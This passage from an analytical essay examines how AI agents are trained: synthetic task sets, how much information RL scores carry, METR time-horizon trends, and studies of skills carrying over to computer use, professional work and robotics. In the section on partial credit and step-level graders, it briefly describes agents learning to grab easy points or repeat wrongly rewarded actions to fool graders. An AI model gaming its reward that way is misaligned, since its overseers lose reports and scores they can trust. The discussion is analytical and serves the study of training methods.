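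A model can imitate a screen from a picture, but the picture doesn't show which tasks people do there or where they get stuck. To learn this, DeepSeek encourages employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their daily work and, if they choose, send back records of the sessions. Its pipeline then imitates the tools in those records and recreates the situations where the model failed. People also validated the 153 rebuilt websites in *WebHarbor* (2026), 15 of which WildAWM uses. So the best synthetic environments still depend on human data, but they need far less of it per task than demonstrations do.

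### Learning from a stronger model

In most of these systems, a stronger model writes the tasks or supplies the demonstrations. The agent may just be copying skills that the stronger model already has. That would help small developers but not a lab whose model is already the best.

WildAWM's results partly support this objection. Wang and colleagues sorted the outside tasks into four groups by how many leading models could solve them. Their trained agent improved by 19.9 and 12.2 points on the two middle groups but showed no clear gain on the hardest, which was also difficult for its teacher. RL without the teacher's demonstrations produced about half the average improvement, raising the score from 42.8 to 48.1. Even then, models of roughly the teacher's ability had written the tasks and shown they were solvable.

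DeepSeek-V3.2 is a better precedent for a leading lab. The model that wrote its synthetic tasks could solve only 12% of a sample of them on the first attempt, yet training on the tasks improved a model from the same family. The pipeline needed no outside expert because each task came with a program that had already solved it. This works when a program can construct and check the answer, as with a trip plan, but no such program exists for a persuasive letter or a sensible legal strategy.

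Weaker models can also write tasks that stronger ones fail. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest public models, solves about 60% of a held-out sample of WildAWM's tasks in one attempt and leaves 27% unsolved after eight. Open models built all of these tasks and solved each one at least once, sometimes with hints, so GPT-6 Astra could have something to learn from the ones it fails. But it beats those open models on most outside tests, so some of the tasks it fails may have vague instructions or graders with odd requirements. Someone would have to train a model of that strength on the tasks and test it on real software to find out whether they teach it anything useful.

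### Telling a useful set from an empty one

The number of tasks in a synthetic set is a poor measure of its value, so a buyer should begin by checking a random sample. People, or models that had no part in making the tasks, can attempt them and check whether the grader scores the answers correctly. They should also submit plausible wrong answers, as Xie and colleagues did. If a tenth of the passes are false, the buyer should be especially wary when the model rarely succeeds.

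The next check is how often the model that will train on the tasks passes them. As with handmade tasks, a set that the model always passes or always fails is useless for training it.

Tasks of suitable difficulty can still be shallow. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) proposes a measure of depth for tasks in a command-line terminal, counted in the agent's turns. Existing synthetic datasets had median depths of only 5 to 9 turns. Among the paper's own tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could solve, the median was 45. The paper's tasks cost about $1.08 each to generate. A task can also appear deep only because its instructions come in several parts. When the researchers merged the parts for 25 tasks, the depth did not fall for 68% of them. A buyer could similarly check whether the later steps of a chained task depend on the earlier ones.

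None of these checks can replace a test on real software. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026), which concerns simulators in engineering, argues that some real data is always necessary because a simulator's output alone can't show whether its data will help. The same reasoning applies to agents. Labs already compare results with and without a supplier's data, and the same comparison works for a synthetic set, as long as the test uses programs that nobody copied. Repeating it with half the set shows whether the other half adds anything. In Echoverse, scores inside the worlds kept rising as the researchers added trajectories, while scores on live websites stopped improving. A developer who looked only at scores inside the worlds would have kept paying for data that no longer helped on live websites.

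Such a trial is worth running even when the tasks are almost free. At $1 each, 100,000 tasks would cost $100,000 to write, but training on them would cost $48 million, based on Erdil and colleagues' estimate of $480 in compute per task for one training run. A pilot with 1,000 tasks would cost about 1% of that. It might miss gains that appear only with many environments, but it would expose a set of tasks whose buttons don't work or whose graders accept wrong answers.

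## Allowing for the length of the task

Training on a million short tasks won't necessarily prepare an agent to work for a whole afternoon. Longer tasks are closer to that work but produce fewer scores per hour. In two hours, an agent working at a person's speed could receive 24 scores on five-minute tasks or one score on a two-hour task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If the speedup is the same for both kinds of task, the ratio is still 24 to 1.

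### How much one score can teach

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model passes a share p of its attempts, the average is:

bits per attempt = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The result of one attempt at a task can provide up to 1 bit of information if the pass rate is 50%. At a 3% pass rate, the maximum is about 0.19 bits, because nearly every attempt fails and another failure reveals little. Twenty-four short tasks with a 50% pass rate could therefore provide up to 24 bits, more than 120 times as much as a two-hour task with a 3% pass rate.

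Long tasks tend to have low pass rates because they offer more chances to go wrong. Suppose a two-hour task consists of 24 five-minute pieces, and an agent gets each one right 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole task only 2% of the time (0.85²⁴). Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this is only a rough model.

When every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing, so the developer also needs enough attempts to see at least one success.

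*Illustration: what pass-or-fail scores can supply, assuming independent attempts.*

| Pass rate | Maximum bits per attempt | At least one success in 16 | In 64 | In 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 3% | 0.19 | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 8% | 27% | 47% |

Groups of 16 attempts, as in the spreadsheet example, would usually be useless at a 2% pass rate. With 128 attempts, the developer would probably see a success or two. That group would cost $960 at the $7.50 per attempt that Erdil and colleagues projected, or $13 to $128 at the 10 cents to $1 that Greenblatt guessed in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. Long rollouts are expensive, as Patel said, but on these figures a large group of them costs about as much as making a good task by hand, or less.

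Choosing tasks by length alone would waste some of that money. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes. But on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR makes six attempts at each task, and more attempts would produce mixed results on more tasks, but many tasks of the right length would still have taught GPT-5 little.

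### Ord's comparison with pretraining

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that this problem would limit what RL can achieve. The essay compares how much information a model can receive per token in pretraining and in RL.

In pretraining, the model predicts each token in the text. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. But most tokens are fairly predictable from the text before them, so Ord estimates that each one supplies about 3 bits for most of training. As a check, he divides his estimate of GPT-4's storage capacity, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens and also gets about 3 bits per token.

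In RL with pass-or-fail scores, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a score, which provides at most one bit of information. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as typical for the reasoning problems of early 2025, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For a software task that takes a person about an hour and a half, he guesses a million output tokens, or at most a millionth of a bit per token. He puts the overall gap between pretraining and RL at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and expects it to widen as tasks get longer, since even a month-long project would provide at most one bit.

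Ord's best guess is that RL has nevertheless worked so well because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. A DeepMind system that far surpassed people at Go, for instance, couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. Pretraining on the internet, by contrast, taught models about thousands of subjects that their developers never had in mind. Ord therefore expects models trained mainly by RL to improve on the tasks that labs choose and to surprise their developers less often with other abilities.

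### How far the argument goes

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, which a model may not reach in either kind of training. He adds that the bits differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.

The spreadsheet experiment shows how large that difference in value can be. Its roughly 61,000 rollouts could supply at most 61,000 bits. At 3 bits per token, pretraining would supply as much from about 20,000 tokens, or some 15,000 words. Another 15,000 words of ordinary web text would be very unlikely to raise the model's score by four points, as RL did. The model had already learned a lot about spreadsheets in pretraining, and the rollout scores helped it choose among things it could already do. Counting bits therefore gives a poor estimate of how much RL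 an agent needs, although RL is still wasteful on tasks the agent almost never passes.

A second essay by Ord, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used two charts published by OpenAI. They showed how its o1 model's score on a mathematics competition changed with more RL compute and with more inference compute, meaning the compute a model uses when it answers. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because the gain from RL was about half as large, RL would need 10,000 times more compute to match what inference achieves with 100 times more. Ord also estimated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL compute.

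Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but doubts the size of these numbers. OpenAI had removed the figures from the compute axis, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from only a few points. A better algorithm can also change the slope. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method in the spreadsheet example. Epoch AI thinks that RL has probably become considerably more efficient since o1, in large part because of better and more varied tasks.

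Its other reply is that costs are falling. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because smaller models can learn from the outputs of larger ones. That makes a long task cheaper to run next year, but a lab training the strongest model still pays today's price for each attempt.

### Giving credit for part of the work

A grader that can detect partial progress supplies more information than one that only records pass or fail. Suppose the two-hour task has four half-hour stages that the agent must complete in order. If it succeeds at each five-minute piece 85% of the time, it completes a given stage 38% of the time. Scoring the number of completed stages supplies up to 1.5 bits per attempt, about ten times as much as scoring only the final result. Under pass-or-fail scoring, all 16 attempts in a group would fail 72%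 of the time. With partial credit, all 16 would very rarely receive the same score.

Ord also discusses this remedy, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a finely graded score. Amazon AGI Lab recommends partial credit, which is useful advice from developers who train agents but weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The main danger is that an agent learns to collect the easy points and neglect the rest of the task. For example, an agent preparing a tax return might get three-quarters of the credit for gathering receipts and then file the wrong form. Developers can reduce this risk by giving most of the credit for the final result.

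Partial credit is easiest to award on tasks made up of separate parts, but these hardly count as long tasks. METR does not treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a developer could split them up and grade each one separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Nobody can list the stages in advance, so a grader may have nothing to check until the end.

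A step-level grader goes further and scores individual actions. Under the usual form of GRPO, if one mistake ruins an attempt of 500 actions, the other 499 get the same penalty. A model that reviews the whole attempt could find the mistake and penalise only that action. In building AgentNet, Wang and colleagues had Claude compare the screen before and after each action, and excluded the mistaken actions from training. Their overall method greatly improved their agent, but it combined several changes, so the separate effect of excluding mistakes is unclear.

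The team was also training by imitation, which doesn't reward an agent for fooling the grader. In RL, even a step-level grader that judges 98% of actions correctly would misjudge ten in an attempt of 500, and the agent may learn to repeat actions that were wrongly rewarded. Some actions are also hard to judge when they happen. For example, deleting a column might be harmless tidying, or it might cause a report to fail an hour later.

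### Starting near the end, and starting small

A developer can also save an environment partway through a successful attempt and have the agent practise from there. If the agent starts the two-hour task at the 90-minute mark, only six pieces remain, and it succeeds 38% of the time instead of 2%. A success then takes fewer than three half-hour attempts, compared with about 50 full attempts, or 100 hours of work at a person's speed, from the beginning. Once the agent finishes reliably from the 90-minute mark, the developer can move the starting point back to the one-hour mark, and eventually to the beginning.

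Starting an agent partway through a task requires at least one trajectory that reached that point, and software that can return to that exact state. Copies of websites suit this well because the developer controls the database and can reset it, which isn't possible with a real bank. AgentSynth's pipeline does something similar when it makes tasks, since each new step starts from the desktop as the previous step left it. But the agent starts from work that someone else did well, so it may learn to finish a clean set of accounts but not to recover from the mistakes it would have made in the first hour.

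A simpler remedy is to raise the difficulty gradually. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that they want a smooth range of difficulty, for example some tasks the model never passes, some it passes 5% of the time and some 30%. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it begins to pass some of the harder ones. One researcher added that the tasks should share skills, because otherwise practice on the easy ones won't help with the hard ones. *WebGym*'s gain from a better mix of easy and hard tasks offers some support for this, though its developers changed the limit on steps at the same time.

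Training on short tasks may also prepare an agent for long ones. If practice on five-minute tasks raised the agent's success rate on each piece of the two-hour task from 85% to 95%, its pass rate on the whole task would rise from 2% to 29%. The agent would then have little left to learn from five-minute tasks, but it would pass about 74% of half-hour tasks and about 54% of one-hour tasks. The developer could move on to those without having to train on tasks that the agent almost always fails.

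Some indirect evidence suggests that skill does extend to tasks longer than those used in training. Erdil and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that an attempt at a demanding RL task used about 100,000 tokens. Ord guessed that OpenAI's o3, released that April, used about a million output tokens on the longest software tasks it could do half the time. If both figures are roughly right, o3 could work well beyond the usual length of its training tasks. However, OpenAI may have trained it on longer tasks than Erdil and colleagues knew of. Also, some skills, such as noticing that an assumption from two hours ago was wrong, hardly come up in short tasks.

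### Progress as tasks grew longer

METR's measurements can show whether progress slowed as tasks lengthened. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then has an agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's success rate. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore need much less than two hours to complete a two-hour task.

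Doublings of the horizon have come faster over time, whereas each should have taken longer than the last if long tasks made training much less productive. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time at about 210 days and noted that it had shortened in 2024 and 2025. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report from The Information that the doubling time was about 3.6 months in METR's update of November 2026.

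| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical rate, as of 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The same update found that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly the level these models have already reached.

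This is strong evidence that the length of tasks has not yet slowed agents' progress on software work that a program can check. It doesn't refute Ord's point that developers could increase RL compute enormously because they started from so little. A lab that raises RL from 5% to 50% of its training compute gets a tenfold increase, but it can do that only once. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted for this reason that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 they were still growing about tenfold a year.

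### Why the longest measurements are uncertain

The suite METR introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, but only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. It put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, added much longer tasks, but their human times are also estimates.

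The direction of the trend is more certain than any single horizon. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, which would be hard to explain if its true horizon were very short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

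However, multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI models barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the recent speed more impressive, because o3 had already reached an hour and a half in early 2025 and nearly all the growth since then has been in the range where difficulty climbs faster.

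A more serious limitation is that METR's main suite consists of self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated task length at 80% success is 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

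Length doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. If an agent had an 80% chance of completing 12 minutes of work and its risk of failure stayed constant, it would complete a three-hour task less than 4% of the time. But OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October without help, up from 23% in March. Staff may choose long tasks that suit the agents, which would inflate that figure. Even so, many of the failures on short tasks must have other causes, such as vague requests or missing context.

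Some of METR's newer tasks call for judgement, and agents do much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Training on such work would require long attempts and expensive grading. If an expert charging $100 an hour needed an hour to judge each design, grading 64 attempts at one task would cost $6,400. If all 64 designs failed, the model would learn nothing from a pass-or-fail score.

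## Measuring how much skill carries over from other data

Developers would need much less of this expensive practice if agents learned most of the skill from other training. Researchers call it transfer when a model applies what it learned from one kind of task to another. For example, an agent that learned to plan and check its work by programming might need only a few examples to learn to process insurance claims.

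In June 2025 Barnett and colleagues wrote that the skills models learned through RL in a few specialised environments "generalize poorly", and that the models soon broke down outside the situations they had practised. They expected training across thousands of varied environments to fix this. If they were right about narrow training, a developer with excellent programming data but no insurance data would still produce a poor insurance agent.

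### Leaving a field out

A lab could measure transfer by training three versions of one model and testing each on insurance claims:

- Version A has no agent training.
- Version B has agent training in every field except insurance.
- Version C has agent training in every field, including insurance.

share of the gain that comes from transfer = (B − A) / (C − A)

If the versions score 10%, 40% and 70%, half of the gain from agent training came from other fields.

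The lab could then train version B on a few insurance tasks at a time. If 100 tasks raised its score from 40% to 65%, the model must already have had most of the skill and would need little insurance data. If the same rise took 50,000 tasks, a shortage of insurance data could limit the agent's performance.

Transfer can look stronger than it is if a more capable model writes the added examples, because the agent may be copying that model's skill. The same can happen if the lab had already trained the agent on similar tasks, because the field was then never really left out. Most studies cover only part of this design, and these two problems affect many of them.

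### From a calculator to other software

Anthropic's first computer-use model gave an early sign of strong transfer in 2024. According to *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet on just a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the model learned to use other software. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop tasks, while the next-best model of the same kind scored 7.7%.

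Anthropic stresses that the model had to learn one narrow skill, counting pixels accurately enough to put the cursor in the right place. Anthropic's earlier work on images and tools had supplied much of the rest. But the company did not publish the amount of training data, the model's score before this training, or its score after training on more programs, so outsiders cannot calculate how much skill carried over. The model also completed only about one in seven OSWorld tasks, whereas people generally complete 70% to 75%.

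### What 312 demonstrations added

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) reports a much more detailed experiment. Two people recorded 312 tasks on Windows computers in one day, spending about three minutes on each task and about 16 hours in total. AgentNet's annotators recorded about 70 times as many. As with AgentNet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote the missing reasoning for each step.

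The researchers also used Claude to create more training examples from each recording. At every step, they gave it the screen and the history of the person's actions and had it propose nine other actions. This produced 27,000 examples. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on several versions of the data and tested it on 141 Windows tasks.

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None added | 14.9% |
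| 312 human demonstrations | 17.2% |
| 3,120 attempts by Claude at the same tasks | 26.2% |
| Human demonstrations and about 2,800 attempts by Claude | 26.9% |
| Human demonstrations with Claude's nine alternatives at each step | 36.0% |
| *Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself, for comparison* | 32.6% |

The human demonstrations alone raised the score by the equivalent of about three tasks, so they did not bring out a large hidden ability. Most of the improvement came from Claude. Combining Claude's suggestions with the human recordings worked better than copying its complete attempts. He and colleagues explain that a person's recording keeps every suggestion on a path that leads to success, whereas Claude's own attempts can accumulate mistakes. The trained model, PC Agent-E, scored slightly higher than Claude, but the difference is only about five tasks and could be due to chance.

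The number 312 greatly understates the agent data behind this result, because the teacher was Claude, which Anthropic had already trained to use computers. As with synthetic tasks, a lab that has the strongest model has no stronger one to use as a teacher.

All of PC Agent-E's demonstrations came from Windows, but some of what it learned carried over to Linux. On the Linux-based OSWorld tasks that can be completed, its score rose from 4.4% to 10.9%. Its total score rose less, from 11.1% to 14.9%, because the untrained model already passed 87% of OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks. An agent passes these by giving up, which the untrained model did often.

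He and colleagues read through 50 attempts in which PC Agent-E succeeded and the untrained model failed. The main difference was that PC Agent-E planned better, for example by checking for mistakes and correcting them. They saw no significant improvement in its knowledge of particular programs or in the accuracy of its clicks. This may be why PC Agent-E still completed only two of the 42 tasks in LibreOffice, a set of office programs. A smaller model from the same family gained only 1.4 points from the same 27,000 examples, apparently because it lacked the knowledge and accuracy that planning depends on.

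The planning skill was also weaker on long attempts. When the limit rose from 30 steps to 50, PC Agent-E's score fell from 36.0% to 31.4%. It often finished a task, failed to detect that it had finished, and continued until it had undone the work. More than 90% of the demonstrations had 15 steps or fewer, so its training data contained few examples of when to stop after a long task.

### Adding expert tasks in three fields

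Mercor has tested how much a small number of expert-made tasks can improve a model. Its benchmark, APEX-Agents, has 480 professional services tasks, each set in an invented company with its own documents, spreadsheets, emails and chat messages. In *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), Mercor says that fewer than 1,000 expert tasks nearly doubled one open model's score in January. It gives more detail on a later experiment, in which RL on 1,928 tasks raised a large Qwen model's score from 16.1% to 27.3%, a gain of about 54 tasks.

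None of the companies or instructions in the training tasks appear in the benchmark. The model also learned from its own attempts, with no demonstrations from a stronger model, so copying is a less likely explanation than for PC Agent-E. At $200 to $2,000 each, the tasks would cost roughly $0.4 million to $3.9 million. Mercor benefits if labs believe that buying such tasks works, but it has published the training code, the trained models and records of the tests, so others can check the result.

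The training tasks cover management consulting, investment banking and corporate law, the same kind of work as the benchmark. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding data from the field being tested, and doesn't show what the model would have learned from other fields alone. To see whether skills carry over to a different field, Mercor tested the trained models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and their scores rose there too. The smaller of its two models improved more, possibly because it had come to rely on writing code during training.

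The gains also largely persisted after a change of harness, the software that gives a model its information and carries out its actions. The models had trained with specialised tools for documents and email, but in this test they had only general tools for code and files. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Barnett and colleagues' claim, since the skills didn't disappear when the harness changed.

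Mercor found no transfer to GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of difficult academic questions, where any changes in score were within the margin of error. Practice at finding a figure in a company's files evidently did little to help the models answer questions about physics or biology. In DeepSeek's experiment, the training and test tasks were more alike. RL on real search and coding tasks alone did not help its model on other tests of tool use, but RL on the varied synthetic tasks did. This fits Barnett and colleagues' argument that variety is what makes skills transfer.

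Mercor's 1,928 tasks come to about 640 per field. At that rate, 500 fields would need roughly 320,000 tasks, compared with 6.6 million in the earlier illustration based on R1. The 320,000 tasks might cost $64 million to $640 million. But an agent that fails 73% of its tasks is far from ready to do the work, and the experiment doesn't show how many more tasks it would take to reach 80% success.

Faulty software can also lower a model's score and make it seem to need more training data than it does. Before any training, Mercor installed missing programs, repaired a presentation tool that returned nothing even when it had worked, and made similar fixes. These changes raised the smaller model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7%.

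### General models in control of robots

Robot control is a more demanding test of transfer, since text contains little about how to move a gripper around a plate. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Google trained a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations in 2023 to control a robot arm. If a general model could control robots well without such training, that would be strong evidence that a model can learn a field with little data from it.

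Anthropic began testing this carryover with a robot dog. For *Project Fetch* (2025), it randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. The Claude model of the time, Opus 4.1, could not do the tasks alone. In a follow-up, also called *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had the newer Opus 4.7 try them without human help. Opus 4.7 took under 10 minutes on average to complete four tasks that had taken 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

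Anthropic says it had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills. But most of the work was programming, such as connecting to the robot dog's camera and writing code to control the dog, and Claude had plenty of training in programming. Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the dog to bring the ball back, which requires constant small corrections as the ball rolls.

In another Anthropic study, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), language models' general ability did not replace robot data. The researchers gave the models several ways to control simulated robots. When the models chose each movement of an arm, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. No model ever got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up. The models did much better when they could give instructions to a controller with specialised robot training,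 but a model supervising the arm's controller usually did worse than the controller alone.

The researchers worried that the models' pretraining data might have included discussions of standard robotics problems, so they invented a pinball-like game that was new to all the models. All the models played it poorly when they controlled the flippers directly. On the simple control problems, newer models were often no better than older ones on the first attempt but improved more on later attempts. Much of what carried over was therefore an ability to learn from mistakes during a task, which requires no new training data.

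GPT-6 Astra, released that September, was far better at direct control. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that in one set of trials it put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The robotics company XDOF tested it on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the average success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

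General models have overtaken some specialised robot models. In an Nvidia study, an agent running GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of tasks on a simulated benchmark, compared with 51.0% for specialised robot models (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot-control systems. Playground sells robot evaluations, but its ranking agrees with the Nvidia result. Astra is still slow, pausing for seconds at a time to work out its next movement.

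The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), ran a test similar to adding a little data from a new field. Each model had five practice episodes per task with a simulated humanoid and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

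Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. But across all the models tested, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. An average score hides this difference. A household robot developer could do without data on some skills but would still need plenty on others.

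Specialised data may also make robots more reliable. In *Import AI 466*, Clark describes the start-up Sunday, whose robots folded clothes with a 99.1% success rate. Sunday trains a large base model and then improves it with a small amount of data from its own robots. Sunday says that as the base model became stronger, what the robots learned from this data carried over better to unfamiliar homes. This is a company's description of its own product, but it suggests that better general training can make a small amount of specialised data more useful, even if that data is still needed.

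### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn something unfamiliar without training for it. The agent plays simple turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. A few months before Astra's release, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

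ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness that ARC Prize uses for models from every company, in which it had to rely on the notes it chose to carry forward. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long sessions. At the lowest reasoning setting above "none", the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

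The neutral score is better for comparing companies, because every model has the same software, but the 99.9% is more informative about whether Astra needed more training data. OpenAI's harness gave Astra no additional training, so the model must already have had the skill to solve nearly all the games. The neutral harness made it hard for the model to use that skill over a long game.

Astra also needed little practice. With OpenAI's harness and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is evidence against the view that agents need large amounts of experience in each new environment. But the games have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. An agent can't learn a hospital's billing rules by trial and error, because its mistakes would harm patients or their accounts.

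### Training that outsiders can't see

GPT-6 Astra's results count as transfer only if OpenAI hadn't already trained it on similar tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long safety report, has only about a page on the model's data and training. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "targeted training for professional environments" but doesn't name the environments.

机器之心 wrote that Astra could control a robot arm without special robot training. But OpenAI had a separate robotics team until November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026). That doesn't show that Astra trained on robot data, but OpenAI had people who could have supplied some. Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.7 is more useful because it comes from the developer, although "no concerted effort" doesn't rule out robot data.

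The same doubt applies to ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released with some of its games public in March 2026, about six months before Astra came out. The 62.7% and 99.9% scores are for games outside the public set, so memorising the public ones would not have been enough to achieve them. OpenAI could still have trained Astra on thousands of similar games. There is no evidence that it did, but outsiders can't rule it out.

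New test questions can reveal whether a model benefited from seeing the old ones. OpenAI used newer questions for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark but 39.0% on flaws from June to August 2026. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the drop may have come from the newer flaws being harder, but the 100% could still have greatly overstated Astra's ability to attack new flaws. The 39.0% also doesn't show how much of that ability transferred from other skills and how much came from training on similar attacks.

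Open models have this problem too. Mercor knew exactly which 1,928 tasks it added, but it could only suggest that one of the two Qwen models it trained had received much more agent training than the other before the experiment. The first 1,000 expert tasks may look unusually effective because the model's developer had already trained it on many related ones.

Forecasters have reason to care where the robot's shelf-loading skill came from. If it came from general training, insurance and hospital billing may need little data of their own. But if OpenAI quietly built thousands of robot simulations, somebody may have to do similar work for those fields too. A firm with its own software and unpublished procedures could test this by giving a model five of its past cases for practice, as Artificial Analysis did with the robot, and then scoring it on fifty others. No AI lab could have trained on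 those cases unless it had obtained the firm's records.

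## Comparing forecasts of computer use with results

Patel and others said computer use lacked training data, so it is the best field for checking whether a shortage slows progress on agents. People on both sides dated their predictions, and some of those dates have arrived.

### What each side predicted

In his essay, Patel credits Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken with forecasting that an agent would do someone's taxes from start to finish by the end of 2026. They were more cautious in the May 2025 interview, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, in which Patel asked about one task after another and Douglas gave most of the answers.

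| Task | Date | Douglas's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Apply three effects in a row to a chosen photo in Photoshop | May 2026 | "Totally" |
| Book a flight | May 2026 | "Yeah, totally" |
| Do someone's taxes, including checking each receipt and Amazon order | May 2026 | Not "with a high degree of trust" |
| Reliably fill in receipts and company expense reports | End of 2026 | "Absolutely" |
| Reliably do the whole tax job | End of 2026 | "if someone cares about it" |
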